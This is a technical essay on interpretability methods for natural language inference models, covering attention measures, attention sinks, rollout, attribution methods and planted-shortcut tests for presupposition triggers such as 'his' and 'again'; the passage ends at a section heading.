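Azin and colleagues mark two phrases, K1 and K2, in each pair of premise and hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is "If Sarah attends a movie festival, she'll never watch Star Wars again" and the hypothesis is "Sarah has watched Star Wars before". K1 is the noun phrase "Star Wars" in the hypothesis, and K2 is the context phrase "attends a movie festival". They describe K2 as part of the consequent, but here it is in the if-clause.

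They define their two measures in words, and one way to write them as formulas is:

K1→K2 = average weight from K1 tokens to K2 tokens / average weight over all pairs of tokens

K2→special = average attention from K2 tokens to special tokens / average attention from all tokens to special tokens

If the K2 tokens give 0.60 of their attention to special tokens and the average token gives 0.50, K2→special is 1.2. Azin and colleagues use K1→K2 to assess whether a model connects related parts of the sentence, and K2→special to assess whether it treats the context as important to the sentence's structure.

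Neither phrase contains "again", so neither measure includes attention to or from the trigger. An attention head that links words on the same topic could produce a high K1→K2 score for "Star Wars" and "movie festival" even if the premise ended before "again". Computing the score on that shortened premise would test this. A more direct measure would use the attention weight from "before" in the hypothesis to "again" in the premise.

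### Why encoders and decoders give different numbers

In an encoder, K2 can attend to the trigger and the hypothesis, but in a decoder it can attend only to itself and what comes before it. If the premise comes first, K1 can still attend to K2, so the first measure can be computed for both designs.

The second measure means something different in Llama and Gemma, which are decoders. A decoder computes the weights from "attends a movie festival" before it reaches "again" or the hypothesis, so those weights would be the same if the sentence ended differently. Later words affect only the measure's divisor, so attention from K2 to the start token can't show how these models relate the context to the trigger.

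Position also affects the score. If a decoder spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available at each position, the fifth token gives 1/5 of its attention to the start token, and the 25th gives 1/25. If K2 occupies positions 4 to 7 in a 25-token input, K2→special is then 1.24, only because K2 comes early. In an encoder with evenly spread attention, it would be 1.

The special tokens differ too. K2 can attend to all three of BERT's, but in a decoder it can usually attend only to the start token. These differences make it unsafe to compare raw scores between RoBERTa and Llama. Comparing an original sentence with its edited version in one model is safer, provided K2 has the same length and position in both.

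### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even a well-constructed score describes only where a head puts its weights. Since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested recurrent networks with a single attention layer, researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's answer. The paper's datasets included SNLI, where the network used the hypothesis to weight the words of the premise.

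The researchers first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For a recurrent network on SNLI, average agreement was 0.36–0.42 with gradients and 0.43–0.44 with leaving words out. For a simpler network, in which each word's representation did not depend on its neighbours, agreement with gradients rose to 0.53–0.59. They suspected that the recurrent network mixed information between words before the attention layer, so a weight on one word's position could reflect other words.

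Jain and Wallace then kept everything else fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling them often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", with effectively the same prediction. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, a heatmap of the original weights can't show that "waste" was responsible for it.

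Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for each example and did not show that a single model could produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

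Their first experiment replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.01. The learned weights had contributed almost nothing there, so shuffling them was a poor test of attention in general. On detecting diabetes from hospital records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained whole models to copy the original predictions while using different attention. They succeeded, but the new models' attention differed less from the original than the weights Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information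 about which words mattered. On an anaemia dataset, however, the new model's weights worked just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only single texts with two possible labels, not NLI. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend their method, which trains a model to match another model's predictions while using different attention, to NLI and question answering. The method did not produce different attention for those tasks. This suggests that attention is harder to replace in NLI, though an alternative may still exist.

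Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the use of attention to find which input words affected a prediction. They argued that saliency methods address this goal directly and usually take into account the whole computation from embeddings to output, whereas attention weights describe only one step. The paper reports no new experiments. It also acknowledges that attention matters more in tasks with two texts, and that studying what attention does inside a model is a legitimate goal of its own.

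K1→K2 belongs to that second kind of study because it concerns a connection between phrases rather than the importance of one word. The objection still applies when a researcher uses K1→K2 to explain a label. Attention weights are the same for the entailment score and the neutral score, so they can't show which label a link made more likely.

A 2026 comparison complicates the preference for saliency. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jantsch and colleagues ranked input tokens with several methods. They replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the correct next token, and separately replaced all the others, which should preserve it. The table combines both tests into one score, and higher is better:

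| Ranking method | Factual sentences | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Average attention beat integrated gradients on all three datasets, though only narrowly on film reviews. These results fit neither the claim that attention is useless nor the claim that any saliency method is better than attention. But they concern the influence of single tokens on the next word, so they don't directly support scores between two phrases in an NLI pair.

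Other recent work has shifted from whether attention is an explanation to what a particular pattern computes. The most common pattern, heavy attention to special tokens, is directly relevant to K2→special.

### When attention to a special token means nothing

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. If attention had been spread evenly across their inputs, each separator would have received less than 1%. Over 90% of the separators' own attention went to themselves and each other, so they collected little information from the words. This counts against one possible explanation, that separators collect information about a whole passage for other tokens to use.

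The researchers proposed instead that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. In one head, the objects of verbs attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Gradients also indicated that, from layer 5 onwards, changing attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's predictions of masked words. High attention to a separator could therefore mean that the head is effectively switched off at that position.

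Researchers now call a token that attracts a large share of attention from many positions an attention sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require one. In the simplest case, a single layer has to output the average of the preceding content when it reaches a signal token, and zero everywhere else. (Ran-Milo calls the signal a trigger, but it has nothing to do with presupposition.)

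The attention weights must add up to 1 even where the correct output is zero. If the layer put that weight on content tokens, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the layer could not then output their average at the signal. It must therefore put nearly all the weight on the start token, whose value vector can be zero. A version of attention whose weights need not add up to 1 solves the same task with no weight on the start token.

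Heads in large models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with high attention to the start token had consistently little effect.

This undermines the intended reading of K2→special. A rise in the measure could mean that the context plays a larger role in the model's representation of the sentence, or nearly the opposite, that more heads had no function to perform at "attends a movie festival". The weights alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

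Later work made the choice harder by showing that some sinks carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied transformers that process images. In one group of heads, mostly in early and middle layers, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth of the normal size, so attending to it changed almost nothing. In another group, mostly in deeper layers, the value vector was of normal size and the sink sent much the same information to many positions. Setting the sink's value vector to zero had little effect on the first group but a clear effect on the second.

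*BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, also cites recent evidence that the sink encodes global information and influences the output. How much of this applies to NLI models is uncertain, but researchers can no longer assume that attention to the start token never affects the output.

A count restricted to special tokens can also miss sinks. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token to the 16th position and found that both the token and the first position still attracted heavy attention. In Llama 2 7B, the sink score of the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that removing the start token affected the sink only in the shallowest layers. If a researcher omits the start token from a decoder's prompt, the first word of the instructions can become a sink, and K2→special will not count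 it.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can also act as a sink. Clark and colleagues found that heads in BERT's deepest layers often attended to full stops and commas. Conditionals usually have a comma right after the if-clause, next to K2, so an edit that moved attention from a separator to the comma would lower the measure even though the heads were still attending to a sink.

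Sinks affect K1→K2 as well. Suppose K1 gives 0.60 of its attention to special tokens and a quarter of the remaining 0.40, or 0.10, to K2. If the special tokens' share rises to 0.80, K2 gets only 0.05, even though it still receives a quarter of the attention to ordinary words. Reporting K2's share of the attention to ordinary words would separate the two effects. Dropping special tokens from the analysis entirely is risky, though. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) points out that conclusions from words alone are unwarranted if the special tokens affect the prediction.

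### Weighting by the size of the vectors

One repair is to measure what each position adds to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the weight with the length of the weighted vector:

contribution of j to i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. If that matrix leaves the vectors unchanged in the three-token example, the separator drops from first place to last, with a contribution of 0.07, compared with 0.49 for "his" and 0.09 for "lawyer".

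In BERT, this method greatly reduced the apparent role of special tokens and punctuation. The more weight a separator received, the smaller its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. These results support the idea that attention to separators often does nothing. The method would also be a useful check on K2→special. If the raw measure rises after an edit while the weighted measure stays the same, the extra attention probably had little effect.

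Kobayashi and colleagues found that common words had much smaller vectors than rare ones. The possessive "his" is very common, so this method will tend to lower its score relative to those of "lawyer" and "attorney". That may reflect how BERT works, but it makes "his" fairer to compare with "a" than with a noun.

A vector's length also doesn't indicate its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can change parts of the representation that don't affect the label. The method by itself doesn't account for information that earlier layers have already mixed.

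### Rolling attention back to the input

Attention rollout tries to trace that earlier mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, averaged the heads in each layer and then combined the layers. Since each layer adds its output to the token's existing numbers, they assumed that half of the information stays where it is:

A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

W is the table of attention weights for a layer, and I is the identity matrix, which connects each position only to itself. Multiplying the A matrices of all layers gives each input token's share in each final position. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation as multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products.

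Suppose that in layer 1 "lawyer" gives 0.8 of its attention to "his" and 0.2 to itself, while the start marker attends only to itself. In layer 2, the start marker gives 0.6 to "lawyer" and 0.4 to itself. After the adjustment, the weight from "lawyer" to "his" is 0.4 and the weight from the start marker to "lawyer" is 0.3, so the path from "his" to the start marker scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The raw weights in layer 2 would give "his" a score of zero.

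Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout did only slightly better than raw attention on a DistilBERT model trained for sentiment, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticised the lack of any test whose correct answer was independent of the model.

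Attention rollout is a poor choice for decoders. Abnar and Zuidema warned that it would favour early tokens, because later positions can attend to them but not the reverse, and advised correcting for the number of tokens available at each position. Attention sinks make this bias worse. If every later token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token in each layer, rollout halves this to 0.3 to account for residual connections. The first token can attend only to itself, so its share grows with each layer. After ten layers it has 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, of the total, leaving 3% for all other tokens combined.

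A more elaborate method of using attention weights is not necessarily more faithful. In tests by Jantsch and colleagues, rollout scored 2.46 on factual sentences, worse than a random order, and 28.85 on reading comprehension, where simple averaging scored 72.40.

### Selecting heads by their effect

The third repair keeps the heads separate and examines only those that affect the answer. To find them, a researcher can switch off one head at a time, or replace its output with its output on another sentence, and record the change in the entailment margin. In a related approach, *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) identifies inactive heads using value vectors and head outputs as well as attention weights, then sets their outputs to zero to check that performance hardly changes.

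Averaging attention over all heads can give a very different result from using only the heads that affect the model's output. Jantsch and colleagues measured the effect of each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B on completing a sentence with the right name. About 900 had a negligible effect, but they would supply about 88% of the measurements in an average over all heads.

Researchers should select the heads on one set of sentences and measure attention on another, because with so many heads to test, some will seem to matter by chance. A head may also seem unimportant only because another head compensates when it is switched off.

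A head that passes this test may simply be attending to the next word. Clark and colleagues found five heads that gave more than half of their attention to the next word, whatever it was. In "Theo will phone his lawyer", such a head would link "his" to "lawyer", and so would a head that connects possessives with their nouns. Adding an adjective distinguishes the two. In "Theo will phone his new lawyer", the next-word head would link "his" to "new", while the possessive head would still link it to "lawyer".

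## Checking the attribution method against known answers

Attribution methods often disagree about the same text. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, compared the 40 highest-scoring words in each of 100 film reviews and found that integrated gradients and the plain gradient shared only 40% of them. A researcher needs a reason to trust either method before using it to judge how much a model relies on the trigger "his". The most direct way to get one is to test the method on a model known to use a particular cue.

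### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues built such models by planting the cue themselves:

1. Choose a cue that fixes the label. In the simplest case this is one new token, such as "#0" for a negative review and "#1" for a positive one.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert the cue at a random position and set the label to match the cue, whatever the text says. Add these examples to the original data, and make a separate test set in which every example contains the cue.
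3. Train a planted model on the mixed data and a control model on the original data.
4. Check that the planted model scores close to 100% on the planted test set and the control model scores at chance.
5. Compute attributions for the planted model on that test set.
6. Count how often the cue comes top.

The fourth step establishes which feature the model uses, so that the attribution method can be checked against it. BERT averaged 99.91% on the planted test sets, while the control models scored 50%. Since the rest of the text doesn't predict the planted labels, the planted model must be using the cue.

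The researchers also planted two cues made of two tokens. In one, "#0" and "#1" determined the label only if a third token was present. In the other, their order determined the label. To keep the model from treating planted examples differently from ordinary ones, the researchers also inserted single tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels.

If the cue has k tokens, precision is the proportion of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the cue. The table gives BERT's results for three datasets (two of film reviews and one of toxic comments) and three types of cue. The averages are over the nine combinations of dataset and cue type.

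| Method | Range of precision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 |
| IG on class scores, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.44 |
| IG on class scores, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.36 |
| IG on class scores, mask baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.65 |
| IG on probabilities, mask baseline, 1,000 steps | 0.28–0.80 | 0.46 |
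| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.83 |

LIME masks random words in many copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For integrated gradients (IG), the baseline and output mattered far more than the number of steps. Raising the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With a zero baseline, IG scored the same as gradient times input to two decimal places.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and each comes from a single training run. They don't carry over to other architectures. On an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the L2 norm had a precision of only about 0.5 on the two-token cues, while IG on class scores reached 0.67 to 0.95. A method that works on BERT therefore needs retesting before anyone uses it on Llama.

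Bastings and colleagues also chose the planted cues partly because they were easy to represent as highlighted words, and noted that word overlap is more abstract. A method could therefore find "#0" every time and still fail to reveal that a model matches "lawyer" in the premise with "lawyer" in the hypothesis.

A planted shortcut can also consist of ordinary words. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer learned the rule with over 97% accuracy, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of its attention. In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received 12.0%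 of the attention on average, and the uninformative articles in the first half received about 12.6%. A function word can therefore decide the label without standing out in the attention weights, which matters for the lawyer sentences because their crucial edit replaces "his" with "a".

### Newer tests on decoders

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* adapted the idea to prompts for Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. Most examples in each prompt fitted two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. One example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed which rule was right. A faithful method should give that example one of the two highest scores.

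Among the gradient-based methods, the simple gradient norm usually did best, and IG had the lowest accuracy on all six tasks. This comparison was somewhat unfair to IG, because the other gradient methods explained the difference between the right answer and the answer under the rival rule, while IG explained only the probability of the right answer. IG did better with a zero baseline than with a padding baseline on Gemma 2 2B, the only model on which the researchers compared the two. Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models.

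Removing one example at a time worked best overall but still missed many key examples. In one task, the rule was to pick either the letter in a fixed position or the odd one out. Without the key example, Gemma 2 2B was right 98.0% of the time when position was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time otherwise, so it evidently used position by default. Removal gave the key example the top score in only 56.0% of cases. When the default rule is correct, the model may not need the key example, so a low score for it may be accurate. The answer key is then less certain than in the planted-shortcut test, where the control model had to score at chance. The same problem would arise with an NLI model that answers entailment by default, since "his" might make no difference to its label.

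### Comparing attributions across translations

Zaman and Belinkov tested NLI models without planting anything in them. They reasoned that if a multilingual model gives similar outputs for a sentence pair and its translation, a faithful attribution method should give matching words similar scores. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, on English MNLI, with three training runs each, and computed attributions for English pairs and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. They used a program to match the words, and for each English word they added up the scores of all the foreign words matched to it. They then calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the English words' own scores.

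The table gives this correlation for attributions of the top label's score. The plausibility column comes from BERT models trained on SNLI and measures how well the attributions agree with the words people highlighted as reasons for the label.

| Method | Correlation across translations | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.651 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.06 | 0.395 |
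| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.633 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.19 | 0.473 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.653 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.437 |

The plain gradient was the most plausible method but not the most consistent across translations, though it beat gradient times input in plausibility by only 0.002. Layer activation is a clearer case, with high consistency but low plausibility. Lu and colleagues also found that usefulness to people differs from faithfulness. They showed crowdworkers only the top-scoring words of a review and asked them to guess its label. IG did best on film reviews, and LIME did slightly worse than random words. But LIME found planted shortcuts in BERT more reliably than IG did.

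Layer activation also exposes a weakness in the translation test. The method came second overall, even though it measures only how large a token's internal values are and doesn't use the label scores. Ranking words by rarity might do well too, since rare words often have rare translations. Consistent scores are therefore only weak evidence for a method, though inconsistent scores are evidence against it.

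The correlation is also insensitive to whether the possessive or its noun scores higher, which is the comparison that matters most for possessives. Suppose the five words of "Theo will phone his lawyer" have the same ranking in English and German, except that "lawyer" ranks first and "his" second in English, and the reverse in German. The rank correlation is still 0.9.

Norms did much better than means in both this test and the planted-shortcut test. For IG and gradient times input, Bastings and colleagues summed the signed products, which gives the same ranking as taking the mean. The poor results they report for these two methods therefore don't show how either would perform with an L2 norm.

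### Erasing words

Erasure tests remove words from the input and measure how the output changes. Let p(x) be the probability of the model's label for the full input and r the highest-scoring words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's probability drops when we remove the words the method marks as important, and sufficiency is how much it drops when we keep only those words. A faithful method should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose the model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 for the lawyer pair, 0.55 without "his" and "lawyer", and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

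Researchers often average results over several sizes of r. Zaman and Belinkov used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In a nine-word NLI pair, the three smallest sizes are each less than one word, so the result depends on rounding.

Zhou and colleagues point out that removing words one at a time also fails when either of two cues is enough to produce the model's prediction, because removing the first doesn't change it.

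The most common objection is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. "Theo will phone lawyer" is not normal English, so the probability may fall because of the odd wording rather than the missing possessive. Zaman and Belinkov argue that using altered inputs also favours methods such as occlusion, which compute their scores by hiding parts of the input in a similar way. In their study, comprehensiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.32 across all methods and settings. Gradient times input scored 0.31 with the L2 norm and 0.29 with the mean, although the correlations across translations were 0.72 and 0.06. They concluded that noise from the unnatural inputs hid the differences between methods. This is plausible, but a test that separates methods more widely isn't necessarily more accurate.

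Another problem is that removing the important sentences has a limited effect on generative models because they can fill in plausible text from memory (*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, 2026). In NLI, a model could similarly infer "Theo has a mother" after the words that support it are removed.

Researchers proposed two remedies in 2026. Huang and Chan improved a softer form of erasure, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. Methods with higher average scores keep more words, which distorts the comparison. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18. Random scores also beat IG on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089 (higher is better in this version of the measure).

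Huang and Chan corrected this by raising every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected proportion of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. But several methods still did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness, including attention on Llama and the plain gradient on Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained, which seriously limits their use for presupposition, where the trigger may be one or two words out of nine. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that the altered embeddings may still be unlike natural text.

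*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes changing the training instead, so that inputs with masked words are no longer unfamiliar to the model. In the paper, an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered that kind of intervention. Researchers could apply this to NLI by masking random words during fine-tuning, but they would then be explaining the newly trained model, which might use possessives differently from the one they wanted to study.

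Erasure is still common in work on decoders. Walker and Ewetz used it to test their attribution graphs on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The graphs beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The consistency is impressive, but all 40 comparisons are open to the objection that erasure produces unnatural inputs.

### Randomised weights and unsuspected shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues also mention two kinds of check that Adebayo and others proposed in 2018. In the first, a researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time starting from the output, and recomputes the attributions. If "lawyer" still gets the highest score when all the weights are random, the score can't be evidence of how the trained model reached its label. In the second, the researcher trains a new model on shuffled labels and compares its attributions with the original model's.

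A score based only on the size of a word's embedding would fail the first check, because randomising the later layers leaves the embeddings unchanged. Passing both checks isn't strong evidence for a method, because one that assigned new random scores each time would also pass.

In all the planted-shortcut tests so far, the researcher knows which cue to look for, which may not be true in real studies. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens without that knowledge in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

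The attribution methods could detect the tag and stripes when the researchers knew about them and examined images that contained them. They did less well on the blur. On images without the cue, the attributions didn't reliably distinguish models that relied on a shortcut from normal ones. The methods also highlighted cues in models that didn't use them.

In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been told about possible shortcuts couldn't use any of the explanations to identify the faulty models. SmoothGrad, the only saliency method in the study, was not effective even for those who had been told. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Neither paper settles the question for text, but the false alarms are a reason to test models that do not use the trigger as well as models that do.

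### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some attribution methods can't guarantee better answers than guessing about how a model responds to changes in its input. The main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including IG. A method is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone.

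For example, suppose F has a single input t, with baseline t = 0 and real input t = 1. By completeness, the IG score equals F(1) − F(0), but the researcher wants to know whether F changes when t moves slightly away from 1.

| Model | IG score | Does F change near t = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| F = t | 1 | yes |
| F = min(1, 2t) | 1 | no |
| F = max(t, 1 − t) | 0 | yes |
| F = 1 | 0 | no |

A score of 0 or 1 is compatible with either answer. The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the real input. In the worst case, the probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

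The proof assumes that the input can vary around its real value, with the baseline outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave as specified near the real input and follow different straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes but not for larger ones.

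The result is about what a method can guarantee for every model in the set, so it doesn't imply that IG fails on a particular trained encoder. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. IG was close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

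The first assumption doesn't hold if the baseline is the edited sentence, with "a" in place of "his". But IG then provides no information beyond what running the model on both sentences gives. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend querying the model repeatedly. In their example, checking ten pixels for a watermark takes about 20,000 queries, while the lawyer comparison takes two per item.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated in the data. Equally accurate models can then rely on different features. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between those models, so it can't be stable across them unless it leaves some features unranked. Possessives and repeated nouns nearly always occur together in simple presupposition data, so two training runs could produce models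 that rely on different cues. A difference between their attributions therefore isn't necessarily an error in the method.

### Planting a possessive or "again"

Since the theorems rule out a general guarantee, a researcher should test the chosen method on the same architecture and the same kind of sentence as in the main study. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a dry run on models that are certain to use known features. For presupposition, three planted models are useful, each trained with a different rule:

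| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis | Planted label | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive | Robin will phone his lawyer. | Someone has a lawyer. | entailment | his |
| Possessive | Robin will phone her lawyer. | Someone has a lawyer. | neutral | her |
| "Again" | The train did not stop again. | There was a train. | entailment | not, again |
| "Again" | The train did not stop later. | There was a train. | neutral | not, later |
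| "Again" | The train did indeed stop again. | There was a train. | neutral | indeed, again |
| "Again" | The train did indeed stop later. | There was a train. | entailment | indeed, later |
| Overlap | Robin will phone his lawyer. | Someone has a lawyer. | entailment | both nouns |
| Overlap | Robin will phone his attorney. | Someone has a lawyer. | neutral | both nouns |

The natural label is entailment in every row, so understanding the sentences doesn't help a model predict the planted labels. A control model that always answers entailment scores 50%. In the "again" set, neither the last word nor the choice between "not" and "indeed" predicts the label by itself. The overlap set also needs versions with "Someone has an attorney", so the model has to compare the two nouns.

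The researcher should vary the names, verbs, nouns and positions across the planted examples, and keep some nouns and verbs only for testing. Bastings and colleagues made their datasets 20% larger by adding planted examples, a reasonable starting point. Ordinary training items that contain the cue words could contradict the rule, so the researcher should remove them first. This means removing premises with "his" or "her" for the possessive model, premises with "again" or "later" for the "again" model, and items with any of the planted nouns for the overlap model.

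The attribution settings must be the same as in the main study, including the output, baseline and reduction. The following pass marks are suggestions for a test with 400 items per rule:

| Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Planted model's accuracy on the planted labels | at least 99% |
| Control model's accuracy on the planted labels | 45–55% |
| Control model changes its label when the cue word changes | at most 10% of pairs |
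| Loss of accuracy on an ordinary NLI test | at most 1 percentage point |
| Possessive model: "his" or "her" has the highest score | at least 90% of items |
| "Again" model: precision for the two correct tokens | at least 0.85 |
| Possessive model: "his" scores higher than "her" for the entailment margin | at least 90% of pairs |
| Overlap model: "his" has the highest score | at most 10% of items |

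The first four checks confirm that the known answers are correct, and the rest test the attribution method. The precision thresholds are demanding but realistic, given how well the gradient's L2 norm performed on BERT. With 400 items, a result of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. All the thresholds should hold in at least three training runs, because Zhou and colleagues found that the amount of attention on planted articles varied widely between runs.

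Locating the cue requires ranking tokens by the size of their scores, while comparing "his" with "her" requires signed scores. An L2 norm may pass the first check but can't pass the second, because it has no sign. A signed sum may pass the second but fail the first. The overlap model tests whether the method wrongly credits the possessive when only the nouns matter, which is the mistake most likely to mislead a study of presupposition.

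If a method fails, the researcher can change its settings and try again on new planted items, since reusing the old ones would favour settings that happened to suit them. A method that passes has found a cue that fully determines the label, which is easier than finding a trigger that the model uses only in part. To test whether the method can detect weaker reliance, the researcher can let the sentence's ordinary meaning predict some of the planted labels too. When Zhou and colleagues varied this balance in their image experiments, most methods' scores didn't consistently follow the change.

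## Testing a reading by changing the input and the model's internal states

An attribution method can pass every planted-shortcut test and still not reveal what a model computed from the tokens it highlights. Consider two rules for the hypothesis "Theo has a lawyer". The possession rule gives F = 1 if the premise implies that Theo has the thing named in the hypothesis. The overlap rule gives F = 1 if the same noun occurs in both sentences. Suppose that t is 1 when the premise contains "his lawyer" and 0 when that phrase is blank, and that h does the same for "lawyer" in the hypothesis. If the test set contains no other premises, both rules reduce to one formula:

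F = t × h

With a baseline of t = h = 0, integrated gradients (IG) gives 0.5 to "his lawyer" and 0.5 to "lawyer" under either rule, as it did for t × o. Using more steps can't separate the rules, because IG is applied to the same function both times. The premise "Theo will phone a lawyer" separates them, because the possession rule gives 0 and the overlap rule gives 1.

Scoring "his" separately distinguishes the possession rule from the overlap rule, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. If p stands for "his" and n for the noun in the premise, the possession rule is p × n × h and the overlap rule is n × h, so IG gives "his" a score of 1/3 under the first and 0 under the second. A model could also answer entailment whenever the premise contains "his" and the noun is the same in both sentences, whoever "his" refers to. That shortcut is also p × n × h, so "his" again gets 1/3. Detecting it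 requires a premise such as "Paul will phone his lawyer".

Overlap is also a relation between two words, which a list of single-token scores can't show. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, looked for overlap in the training data instead. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and collected HANS pairs that it wrongly labelled as entailment. For each one, they retrieved the training pair with the most similar internal representation. The average overlap between premise and hypothesis was 0.56 in the retrieved pairs, compared with 0.40 in random training pairs. This suggests that BERT represented high-overlap pairs similarly, but the researchers caution that a similar training pair may not have influenced the prediction.

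### Margins for the four lawyer sentences

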